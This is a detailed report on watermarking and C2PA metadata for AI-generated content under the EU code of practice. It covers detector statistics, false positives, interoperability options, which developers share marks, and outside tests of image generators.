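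The researchers then built a check that reads both marks and flags contradictions, and it classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The test was fairly easy because they had added the watermarks themselves and knew what to look for. They also signed the records with their own certificate, which isn't on C2PA's trust list, so a strict tool should have warned users about the signer. But a trusted signer could also omit the fact that AI made the content, because C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to disclose it. Signatories of the EU code must disclose it in their own metadata.

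A shared checker has to read several kinds of mark, and it needs a rule for what to tell people when the marks conflict.

### Why a watermark needs its own detector

Text offers the simplest example of how a watermark works. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a scheme based on favoured words. (The scheme actually uses tokens rather than whole words.)

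Before the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into two halves. It then makes the words in one half, the favoured words, slightly more likely to be chosen. The split changes from word to word so that the text doesn't keep repeating the same few words. A detector with the same key recreates each split and counts the favoured words in the text.

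About half of the words in an unmarked text will be favoured by chance. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (favoured words observed − favoured words expected) / √(number of words × 0.5 × 0.5)

If 60% of the tokens are favoured, a 200-token text has 120 favoured tokens instead of the expected 100, and z is 20 / √50, or about 2.8. A 1,000-token text has 600 instead of 500, and z is 100 / √250, or about 6.3.

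Chance alone would produce a z of at least 2.8 in roughly one unmarked text in 400, so a university that used 2.8 as its cut-off would wrongly flag about 25 of 10,000 short human-written answers. A z of at least 6.3 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts. This difference helps explain why the EU code exempts plain text of up to 200 tokens.

Mixing in human writing weakens the signal. If a student writes half of a 1,000-token essay and a chatbot writes the rest, about 55% of the tokens will be favoured and z will fall to about 3.2.

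Susser and colleagues explain that a watermark is weaker where the model has less freedom in what to write next. Computer code is therefore harder to mark than a story, and text in general is harder to mark than images, audio or video.

#### What happens with the wrong key

Now suppose someone checks the 1,000-token text with another company's detector. Its key splits the vocabulary differently, so the first company's favoured words are spread evenly across both halves. The detector counts about 50% of the words as favoured, and z is close to zero, as it would be for human writing.

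Swapping keys wouldn't be enough if the companies used different methods. SynthID's text watermarking software, for example, draws several candidate words using the model's normal probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament between them, in which scores computed from a secret key decide each match. Its detector looks for words with unusually high scores. A detector for a watermark that raises the probability of half the vocabulary counts those favoured words instead, so it couldn't read SynthID's mark even with Google's key. A detector may also need to split the text into tokens in the same way as the model that wrote it.

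Image watermarks can use similar statistics, with bits in place of words. PixelSeal, an open watermark from Meta, hides 256 bits in a picture. About 128 of them would match any given code by chance. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) count the mark as present if at least 167 bits match, which should happen by chance less than once in a million checks.

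#### Why companies keep their keys secret

If a company published its watermark key, anyone could check content for the watermark on their own computer. A journalist could check a leaked document without uploading it, researchers could measure the error rate themselves, and the detector would keep working if the company closed.

But someone with the key also knows exactly what the detector looks for. That makes it easier to remove the mark, or to put it on something the company's AI never made. Metadata doesn't have this problem because the key for checking a signature can't create one.

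Someone with access to a detector can learn about the mark even without the key. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to protect their detectors where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark, and encourage limits on the number of requests per user. They also encourage companies to develop detectors that run locally and don't depend on anyone else's service. These aims conflict, and a company that takes security seriously has good reason to keep its detector on its own servers.

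### More detectors mean more false positives

If every company keeps its own detector, a checking tool could simply try them all. The problem is that each detector adds another chance of a false positive. If there are n detectors, each with a false-positive rate of f, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked item is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The EU code had 103 Section 1 signatories in November. Suppose each had its own detector, and the detectors' errors were independent. If each detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tool that ran all 103 would wrongly flag about 9.8% of unmarked items. At 1% each, it would wrongly flag about 64%.

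| Detectors tried | 0.01% false positives each | 0.1% each | 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **10** | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| **103** | 1.0% | 9.8% | 64% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for the current signatories, because some only sell marking or detection tools, others share a supplier, and no item needs checking by both image and text detectors. Errors may also overlap, with the same odd picture setting off several detectors. But 1% is a realistic rate for text, since OpenAI used it when reporting its detector's results.

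With 103 detectors, each would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% to keep the total at 1%, and a rate that low is hard to demonstrate. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that to show a rate of 0.1% or less with the usual statistical confidence, a detector would have to make no mistakes on 3,688 independent unmarked items. Showing 0.01% would take about ten times as many. Without a limit in the EU code, companies could comply with false-positive rates that are too high for a shared tool.

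### Four routes to compatible watermarks

Companies can make their watermarks compatible in several ways, and the EU code lets signatories choose among them. These methods differ in who has to trust whom, how many false positives they produce, and whether they help with content already online.

#### One watermark for many firms

One company could license its watermark to others, as Google does with SynthID. A single detector can then recognise content from all of them, which is convenient for users and keeps false positives from building up. The EU code allows this.

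The main drawback is that companies depend on the supplier, which may also be a competitor. The supplier can change its prices or terms, and its customers can't easily leave, because under the code they still need a detector that reads their old marks. A security failure would also affect every company that uses the watermark.

If all the companies share a key, a single leak compromises every company's marks. Separate keys avoid this, but the detector then has to try each one, and every extra key raises the chance of a false positive.

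Licensing also helps only with companies that take a licence. Unless every signatory chose the same supplier, the detector would still need a connection to the others.

#### A standard query to every detector

With a common way to query detectors, a checking tool could send a picture to every company's detector and combine the answers. Companies wouldn't have to reveal their keys or change how they mark content, and the tool could find marks added years ago, as long as the companies' detectors still read them.

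This route is the most prone to false positives, because the tool may need to try every detector. The companies would also have to agree on how to interpret results, since a score of 0.8 from one detector might be much stronger evidence than 0.8 from another. And if a company's server is down, the tool can't rule out that company's mark.

Privacy is also a problem, because someone checking a leaked photograph could end up sending it to dozens of companies. The EU code requires the companies to delete it immediately and encourages them to accept, where technically feasible, a derivative that doesn't reveal what the picture shows. Users would still have to trust every company to follow the rules.

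The number of requests could also become a burden. Bontcheva and colleagues say that signatories who choose this route must not send unnecessary requests to other companies' detectors when a tool could read a signpost instead.

#### A public signpost

With a signpost, the checking tool first reads which detector to use, then sends the picture to one company instead of 103.

This can cut false positives sharply. Suppose the tool mistakenly detects a signpost in 1% of unmarked pictures, and each company's detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, both will occur in only one unmarked picture in 100,000. But the tool will miss marked pictures whose signpost is gone. It could try every detector whenever it finds no signpost, but most unmarked pictures would then go to all 103 detectors, and the false-positive rate would climb back to almost 10%.

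Both the signpost and the main watermark have to survive. If 80% of signposts and 90% of watermarks survive a particular route across the internet, and their survival is independent, this method will find 72% of the marked pictures. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because pictures that lose one mark will often lose the other too.

A signpost can be small, but it needs enough bits that random noise rarely matches a valid company number. Seven bits are enough to give each of 103 companies its own number, but random noise would match one of those numbers about 80% of the time. With 16 bits, that would fall to about 0.16%. The extra bits are easier to fit in an image than in a short text.

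Adding a signpost to an image shouldn't cost much. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the cheapest watermark that met their standards cost about a quarter of a US cent in computing per 1,000 megapixels. Keeping the signpost from damaging the main watermark, as the EU code requires, is harder.

Because the signpost is public, it is easier to tamper with than a secret mark, so a tool should treat it only as directions to a detector, not as evidence that AI made the picture. Signposts also can't help with content that companies marked before introducing them.

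#### A joint detector

With a joint detector, users would upload a picture once, to an organisation run by a group of companies, and get one answer.

The organisation could also control false positives better than a tool that combines separate answers. It could test all the detectors on the same unmarked content and set stricter thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate below 1%. Separate companies have less reason to do this, because each would detect less of its own content to reduce an error rate that no single company is responsible for.

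In return, members have to trust the organisation with their keys or their detection software. The organisation would attract attackers, and a failure there could stop detection for the whole group. Members would also have to agree on who pays for it and who runs it. Because the EU code keeps these groups open to any signatory, the groups also need safeguards for members' confidential technical information.

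The group would also need to specify its software closely. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same watermarked files on two types of computer and got different bits from 2 of 13 files, because the machines converted colours differently. At most 2 of the 256 bits differed, which would rarely change whether a file passes, but a borderline file could pass on one machine and fail on another.

### Using watermarks to recover lost metadata

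A watermark can also help people find a metadata record that a platform has stripped from a file. The company stores a copy of the record in an online repository, and the watermark contains a code that points to it. A fingerprint can do the same job without changing the picture. A tool computes the fingerprint from the content and looks for a match in a registry. In guidance written with partner agencies, the NSA (2025), the US electronic intelligence agency, calls the combination of signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint Durable Content Credentials.

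C2PA has a standard way to query these repositories and a list of approved methods, which had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints in September 2026. The list standardises the names of the methods, but a tool that finds a picture without a record still can't determine which of the 44 watermarks to look for.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how well this kind of recovery works, using methods that anyone can download. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but did not develop any of the methods they tested. They put watermarked images, audio and video through dozens of alterations, such as compression, cropping and added noise, and recorded how often the watermark or the fingerprint still worked:

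| | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** (TrustMark and DINOv2) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| **Audio** (AudioSeal and Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| **Video** (Video Seal and ISCC) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

Using both methods helps with images because the methods fail on partly different copies. For video, the fingerprint added almost nothing. The 92% comes from an easier test than picking the right record out of many, since the researchers only checked whether each video contained the code they expected.

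These percentages depend on the mix of alterations, some of which were severe, so they don't predict what would survive on a particular social network. The images were also limited to product photographs, many with plain white backgrounds.

False positives matter for every route to compatibility. When researchers tried 85 unmarked images in four forms each, TrustMark's own detector reported a valid code at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the version. When they compared each result with the code they expected for that image, they got no false positives. Someone checking a stranger's picture has no expected code, so the tool has to look up any code it finds and reject those that no company has registered. A shared tool that checked only for the presence of a mark could have a false positive rate much higher than the 0.1% in the earlier example.

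Fingerprints have a similar problem, which gets worse as the registry grows. With a false-match rate of one in 10 million per comparison, a registry of about 100,000 images would produce one false match for every 100 unregistered pictures that people check. A registry of 10 million would produce an average of one false match per unregistered picture. Near-duplicates, such as the same design on different phone cases, caused many of the errors.

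Companies that use both watermarks and fingerprints also need to add the watermark first, then register the fingerprint of the marked version they publish. Adding a watermark changed the fingerprints of 62% of images so much that they no longer matched the originals under ISCC, the only open fingerprint standard on C2PA's list. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, ISCC's recovery rate for altered copies fell from 47% to 19%.

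Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that neither method is secure against an attacker who knows how it works. They recommend treating a match as a pointer to a possible record that someone still has to confirm, and never as proof that content is authentic. They tested only openly available methods, so it is unclear how well SynthID would do the same job.

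## Which developers now use the same marks?

As of December 2026, many large AI developers attach C2PA's signed metadata to images, and a smaller group also uses Google's SynthID watermark. Sharing is less common for text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text, but no known tool can read the text watermarks of more than one of them.

### How SynthID spread beyond Google

Google first offered its detector portal in May 2025 to check for content made with its own AI (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Nvidia was the first outside company to adopt Google's SynthID watermark. In May 2026, OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs announced that they would use it, and in July Massin named Apple as another partner.

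A company can announce a partnership long before its files carry the mark. The detector's coverage is a rough guide to who has got that far. When Google opened the detector to the public in October, it covered content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to Rijo. The five partners were at different stages:

- Nvidia, the chip maker, chose SynthID for its Cosmos models, which generate video for training robots, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API*. The detector covers Nvidia.
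- OpenAI began with images from ChatGPT, from its coding tool Codex, and from its API. It has since added SynthID to audio. The detector covers OpenAI.
- Kakao, a South Korean internet company, is also covered, but it is less clear which of its products add the watermark.
- ElevenLabs generates voices, and the detector accepts audio, but ElevenLabs was not among the four companies in October. Its watermark may not be live yet, or Google may not have connected it to the detector.
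- Apple was not covered in October either. The detector would work on Apple's models "soon", according to Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*.

So in October three of the five partnerships had produced something that the public could check.

The detector accepts 20 file formats for images, video and audio. For video and audio, it shows which segments carry the watermark. A positive result means that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, but it doesn't by itself identify which of the four companies' models did so.

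Users of the portal have to sign in, there is a daily limit, and the terms ban bulk checks by software. These limits hardly affect someone checking one suspicious picture, but they prevent a social network from using the portal to check every upload. Google has a separate Content Detection API for businesses. In May it was previewing the API, which accepted only images, with selected partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva.

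Google deletes uploads once it returns a result but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. The EU code requires signatories to delete uploaded content immediately, but it is unclear whether a fingerprint counts as content.

The invisible mark has also become more important for Google's own images. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in August Google started letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, while SynthID stays in place. Viewers of images without the visible watermark have to rely on a detector or a platform that reads SynthID for them.

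### Shared marks, separate checkers

OpenAI has used C2PA metadata since 2024, starting with images from DALL-E 3. In May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark, becoming the first major rival of Google to use it in its own output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

This lets Google's detector read OpenAI's images, but OpenAI designed its checker to find only content from its own tools. Suppose one person makes the flooded high street with ChatGPT and another makes it with Gemini. Both pictures contain SynthID, so Google's detector should recognise either. OpenAI's checker would return no result for the Gemini picture, and a reader who tried only that checker might wrongly conclude that the picture had no mark.

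OpenAI planned from the start to eventually extend its checker to other providers' content, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. It also has a verification API that lets other organisations build its checks into their own software.

The same thing happens with metadata, even though C2PA's format is open. Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker looks for Content Credentials that Claude issued, and OpenAI's checker looks for records associated with OpenAI. Any tool that supports C2PA can read both companies' records. One such tool is the Verify page of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard. Google's Gemini app also shows Content Credentials with its SynthID results. For a file of unknown origin, one of these general tools is therefore a better place to start than a developer's own checker.

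#### Files with only one of the two marks

The EU code normally requires signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio and video. OpenAI puts both in its images, but its help page lists only the SynthID watermark for audio. That page may be out of date, since it still describes marking text as a goal.

Anthropic has the opposite gap. Claude attaches Content Credentials to files such as PNGs and JPEGs, but Anthropic describes no watermark for the pixels. A screenshot of a chart that Claude drew would probably have no mark that a tool could read. Signatories can use a single mark if they justify it with documented tests, but it is unclear whether either company is relying on this exception.

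### Four text watermarks

At least four large developers have a text watermark, and they use three or four different methods, depending on how one counts Anthropic's version of SynthID:

| Developer | Method | Text marked by default | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products | No public detector |
| **Anthropic** | Its own version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |
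| **OpenAI** | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| **Meta** | TextSeal | Unclear | Unclear |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. By then, few of its large competitors had explained in practical detail how they would follow the new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

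At first the promise covered only models launched on or after 2 August. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks in the company's own products, including several from before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic lacks "a durable way to scope it by region", according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which adds that it is still considering other approaches. Users can't turn the watermark off, and it also covers Claude's text when the models are accessed through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon hasn't signed the EU code, but its cloud customers can receive text with a mark that the code requires.

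Anthropic limits its text detector to a private preview. Expert organisations of the kinds listed in the EU code can apply, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The company plans to widen access over time.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout, announcing on 5 October that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU over the following weeks, on free and paid plans. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and gives this as one reason for OpenAI's phased rollout.

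OpenAI's watermark covers code as well as prose, according to Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026). This may go further than the law requires, since the Commission's guidelines exempt source code. Anthropic leaves its watermark out of code wherever the exact wording matters, so Claude's code has less of it than its prose.

In OpenAI's own tests, its text watermark was harder to detect in shorter or edited passages. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

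Because regional coverage differs, an essay that a student in Toronto writes with Claude should carry a mark, while one written with ChatGPT normally won't. If a European teacher received an essay from that student through an exchange programme and both detectors came back negative, the teacher could rule out ChatGPT less confidently than Claude.

#### Meta

Meta's researchers have published a text watermark called TextSeal and, in October, an improved version. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) mentions TextSeal in the same sentence as the watermarks that run in Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's products. It says only that Meta "released" TextSeal, so it is unclear whether Meta's own chatbot uses it.

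#### Could one tool read two of them?

Google and Anthropic come closest to using the same marks, because Anthropic adapted the method that Google published. But Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Google's Gemini. Anthropic explains that another company's AI would have a different key.

One program could probably test for both watermarks if the two companies gave their keys and settings to whoever ran it. OpenAI's textGrain would need a separate test.

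No shared interface connected the companies' text detectors in September, according to *Watermarks Without Verification*, and the watermarks OpenAI and Meta have announced since then don't provide one. Google's public detector doesn't accept text. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, as Google did with SynthID-Text. Other developers could then use the method, but they would still need OpenAI's key to detect the watermark in ChatGPT's text.

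A positive result from any of these detectors is therefore narrow. *Watermarking* describes it as showing that the text carries the watermark of one specified provider, model or sampler version, detector version and "key epoch" (the period in which a given key was in use).

Text that passes through two companies' models is even harder to trace. Suppose ChatGPT writes a report in English and Claude translates it into French. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the French version carries Claude's watermark and has probably lost OpenAI's. A tool with both keys would detect that Claude processed the text but not that ChatGPT wrote the original.

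#### Merging a public key with a secret one

TextSeal2, a method from Sander and colleagues, could make text watermarks easier to share. It combines two or more keys into a single "virtual key", which influences the model's choice of words. A company using it can publish one key and keep the others secret.

The company's own detector uses all the keys and loses no accuracy when the company adds more. Someone with only one of M keys sees a weaker signal, because the correlation between that key and the model's choices is the full correlation divided by √M. That is about 71% of full strength with two keys and 50% with four. Evidence grows with the square root of text length, so someone with one of four keys would need roughly four times as much text to be equally sure.

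In principle, several companies could include the same public key alongside their own secret ones, and one open tool could check text from all of them. The companies would have to use the same method, and the tool would have to split the text as each model does. Anyone could use the public key to forge or remove the public part of the mark, although a company could expose such tampering with its secret key. Sander and colleagues suggest publishing keys for individual verifiers, not one key for the whole industry. Meta has not presented the method as its solution for February.

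### The other developers

The practices of several other companies are harder to establish. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* reports that Meta applies both C2PA metadata and an image watermark to its consumer products. But Indicator found earlier that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to content from meta.ai. Meta may have started since then, but the InfoQ article is weak evidence for this because it also says Claude uses a method based on favoured words, which differs from the method Anthropic describes.

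Microsoft helped found C2PA and was already adding metadata to images in 2024, but it is unclear which watermark it now uses for them. Mistral and Black Forest Labs promised to watermark their content by signing Section 1, but their signatures don't show whose technology they chose.

Neither Adobe nor xAI has signed. Adobe still attaches Content Credentials to images from its Firefly generator and has a public checker for them. The Future of Life Institute found no marks on xAI's images in late 2025, but that was before the law applied, so xAI's practice may have changed. Midjourney's current practice is unclear.

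The table compares these developers with the SynthID partners and Amazon. A dash means that the company's current practice is unclear.

| Developer | Signed Section 1? | C2PA metadata | Watermark | Public detector | Where marks apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Yes | Yes, in a growing number of products | SynthID | Images, audio and video | Not limited to the EU |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Images | SynthID for images and audio, textGrain for text | Images and audio, but not text | Text in the EU by default, other marks more widely |
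| **Anthropic** | Yes | Files | Own version of SynthID-Text | Files, but not text | Worldwide |
| **Meta** | Yes | Conflicting evidence | Own, for images | – | – |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | Images | – | Content Credentials | – |
| **Mistral** | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Black Forest Labs** | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Nvidia** | No | – | SynthID, for Cosmos | Google's | – |
| **Kakao** | No | – | SynthID | Google's | – |
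| **ElevenLabs** | No | – | SynthID announced | Not covered by Google's in October | – |
| **Apple** | No | – | SynthID announced | Not covered by Google's in October | – |
| **Adobe** | No | Images | – | Content Credentials | – |
| **Amazon** | No | Images | Own | Yes | – |
| **Midjourney** | No | – | – | – | – |
| **xAI** | No | None found in late 2025 | None found in late 2025 | – | – |

Companies are converging on C2PA for metadata, and the EU code can't be the main reason. OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe and Amazon all used C2PA before the code existed, and Adobe and Amazon still haven't signed the code. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web. Companies had no comparable open standard for watermarks.

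The Commission's list of signatories is also a poor guide to which companies share a watermark and which detector to try. Of the six companies that use SynthID for media or plan to, only Google and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has signed too, but has its own image watermark.

OpenAI adopted a competitor's watermark, SynthID, for images and audio but developed its own for text. SynthID for images was well established when OpenAI adopted it, while methods for text are still changing quickly.

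### Should everyone use one company's watermark?

The simplest way to make image watermarks compatible would be for most developers to adopt SynthID. Heise online reported in May that users had to upload content to one tool after another because many providers could read only their own marks. It said Google and OpenAI's choice of the same system gave hope for a common standard. Each company that joins makes Google's detector more useful, and the public doesn't have to learn about another website.

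SynthID also has a large head start. Google had used it on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, plus 60,000 years' worth of audio. According to Google, people now make a million verification requests a day. A smaller developer that licensed the watermark would get a detector that people already use and wouldn't have to build and defend a watermark of its own.

SynthID may also be more robust than the alternatives. In October 2025, DeepMind's researchers reported results for SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners. It detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations they tested, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37%. These are Google's own results and don't directly apply to the public detector, for which Rijo found no published accuracy rates.

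The main worry is that other companies and the public would depend on a closed detector that a competitor controls. Google decides who can license the watermark, who can use the detector and on what terms. It already changed those terms in May when, according to heise online, it closed a verification portal that didn't require registration and made people use a Google account instead. That is a modest inconvenience, but a newsroom or rival company that relied on the old portal would have had no say in the change.

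*Watermarks Without Verification* raises a related concern about Anthropic's planned text detector. The vendor calibrates the detector, decides who may query it and settles disputes about the results. Someone who thinks a result is wrong can challenge it only with the vendor's own tools. If a single detector covered most of the industry, one company would have this power over most AI images.

A shared watermark would also give attackers a single target, and people want tools to remove watermarks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement in August, a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, the software-sharing site, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

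For text, there is also a risk of settling on one method too early. An industry that had standardised on the best text watermark of 2024 could now find it hard to switch. Sander and colleagues compared several methods on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In ordinary use, SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 all detected about 90% of 200-token answers. With speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft words for it to check, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, while TextSeal2 stayed at 89%. A version of textGrain designed for speculative decoding reached 84% but made generation less efficient. Meta's researchers ran these tests to promote their own method, so the exact ranking deserves caution.

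The case for a common watermark is therefore stronger for images than for text. Most objections to SynthID for images concern control of the detector, not the watermark itself. If Google published its terms for joining, let independent researchers measure the detector's error rates, and let other companies' tools query it, developers could share the watermark while depending much less on Google's goodwill. A shared watermark would still give attackers a common target.

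Even a dominant watermark wouldn't cover developers with no interest in marking their content. The Next Web notes that the developers of many tools behind AI images online have little incentive to adopt these standards, and OpenAI's decision doesn't affect the images those tools produce.

### Is anything ready for February 2027?

In early December, about two months before the EU code's deadline, no signatory appeared to have announced an interoperability solution for its watermark detector. Several existing tools could become part of one.

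Google's detector is the most obvious candidate for images, audio and video. It already reads marks from two signatories, Google and OpenAI. Google would still have to meet the code's conditions on open membership and links to outside detectors. Massin describes Google's partnerships as a push for "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID", but such tools work together only among companies that adopt Google's watermark.

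Developers may be closer to a common access method than they appear to be. Google and OpenAI both have APIs for checking media, and Anthropic has one for text in private preview, but these are separate APIs rather than an industry-standard interface. The code requires this kind of interface to be publicly available, so Google, for example, would have to extend access beyond the selected partners in its preview.

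Text will probably be the harder part. Signatories can keep their text detectors closed to the public, so the most likely result by February is that approved journalists and researchers will have a way to use several detectors, perhaps with one application instead of three. That would fall well short of the goal in a May study of text marking by the European Commission (2026), which defines interoperability as the feasibility of a single detection approach that works for any provider and any technology.

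## What do outside tests find in the files, the detectors and the feeds?

The best-known AI generators now usually put some kind of mark in their files. But companies' own detectors don't always find those marks, and social networks label only some of the AI content people upload. This evidence comes from outsiders who generated content and examined it, whereas the scores for the early codes relied on company documents.

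### Fifty image generators before the law applied

In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University ran the largest test of files so far, looking for marks in images from 50 generators. Article 50(2) did not yet apply, so the results are a baseline and don't show who complied.

The researchers chose popular generators of four kinds:

- **Own model (10).** These companies offered a free generator that ran on their own model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The researchers took them from the top Google results for "AI image generation".
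- **Another company's model, named (15).** These apps and websites said whose model they used. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, for example, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E.
- **Another company's model, unnamed (15).** These products had their own brand and didn't disclose the model. Both this group and the previous one came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store.
- **Hugging Face (10).** The researchers took five of the most downloaded open models and five trending apps from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

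The researchers generated at least two images with each product, using its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. A few generators refused that, so the researchers asked them for an image of a flood in Maastricht instead.

They then read each file's metadata and ran C2PA's public checking tool. They used two watermark detectors, one from Google and an open-source one for a watermark that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used. They also read each product's documentation and any available code. A generator could pass on its documentation alone.

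| Type of generator | Had a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| **Own model** | 8 of 10 |
| **Another company's model, named** | 6 of 15 |
| **Another company's model, unnamed** | 3 of 15 |
| **Hugging Face** | 2 of 10 |
| **All** | 19 of 50 (38%) |

Twelve of the 19 used metadata, five of them following C2PA's standard, and eight used a watermark. Only Gemini used both, which the EU code now requires for images. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, so the share that marked images consistently was 28%.

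Visible labels were rarer. Nine of the 50 generators (18%) used them, and those nine labelled every picture, not just deepfakes. Five of the nine let users avoid the label, for instance by paying for a subscription. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) gives the 18% figure in its journal version. The abstract of an early version gives 8%, probably because it counts only the four generators whose labels users couldn't avoid.

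The 38% is a share of products, so ChatGPT counts as much as an obscure phone app. The most popular generators were more likely to add marks, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher than 38%. The sample also depends on what Google and Apple ranked highly at the time.

The researchers could detect a watermark only if they had access to its detector. They note that Meta, which wasn't in the sample, said it used an invisible watermark but hadn't shared the detector. If a company in the sample had done the same without mentioning it, its images would have counted as unmarked. A few products had no download button, and saving their images another way may have removed the metadata.

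#### Why marks vanish when another company reuses a model

Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 generators. Many of those 40 ran on models whose developers added marks in their own products.

The marks got lost because developers usually added them in a separate step, after the model had generated the picture. A company that downloads the model and builds an app on it has to add that step itself. If a company uses the model through an API, the API may also omit the step, or the company's app may lose the metadata when it converts the picture to another format.

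Stability AI's own DreamStudio service watermarked images, but the researchers found no watermark in images from any of the three versions of its Stable Diffusion model that they tried on Hugging Face. They found watermarks in six products whose providers had never mentioned them. The watermarks came from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with their popular open models, so some of the providers may not have known they were marking anything. Many other products that used the same developers' models had no watermark.

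A service that uses another company's model can also add a mark or replace one. Canva added metadata to images from a Leonardo.Ai model, although the researchers found no mark in images from Leonardo.Ai's own service. Mistral's Le Chat used a model from Black Forest Labs but attached C2PA metadata instead of that company's watermark. A mark may therefore identify the service that delivered a picture but not the model that generated it.

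Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that developers should build robust watermarks into their models. People who reuse a model would then produce marked pictures unless they removed the watermark, whereas now they have to add one themselves. A requirement to do this would also be easier to enforce, because a handful of developers supplied most of the models. The first draft of the EU code included such a requirement, but the final version only encourages the practice.

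The duty therefore falls on whoever offers the finished product. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that a company can become responsible for marks by building its own product around someone else's model, and that most companies take on this responsibility "without noticing". Enforcement could also be difficult, because only three of the 40 generators outside the Hugging Face group came from a provider listed in an EU country.

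### A smaller check after the law applied

The closest thing to a repeat is from 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU duty began. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated nine images and eight videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of the 17 files. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.

The 38% and 88% figures for marking are not directly comparable, because the new sample consists of well-known tools, most of them from companies with their own models, a group that already did well in 2025. The fairer comparison is between eight of ten companies in 2025 and nine of ten tools now. Nobody appears to have retested the small apps and reused models, where most of the gap was.

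The September files do show which marks large companies use:

- **Content Credentials.** C2PA's public checker could verify these in 11 files, from Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway. Grok's files are notable because the Future of Life Institute had found no marks on xAI's images in late 2025.
- **SynthID.** Four files had this watermark: Gemini's image and video, OpenAI's image, and Runway's image. A video from OpenAI's Sora 2 model had Content Credentials but no SynthID.
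- **Other metadata.** Meta AI's image had the IPTC field for AI-generated content but no Content Credentials. Files from Kling and HappyHorse used another field, and C2PA's checker returned an error for them.

Only the four files with SynthID had both signed metadata and a watermark that the researchers could detect. They didn't use Meta's or TikTok's detectors, so they may have missed watermarks in other files. The Runway result needs confirmation because Google hasn't named Runway as a SynthID partner, and the researchers checked for the watermark by asking the Gemini chatbot, which has given other testers contradictory answers.

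The result for Meta matches Indicator's March finding that Content Credentials were missing, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee and has signed Section 1, which requires signed metadata. The IPTC field on its own has no signature, so anyone could add or delete it unnoticed. The result doesn't show that Meta broke the law, because the grace period for older systems was still running.

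### Do detectors recognise their own company's content?

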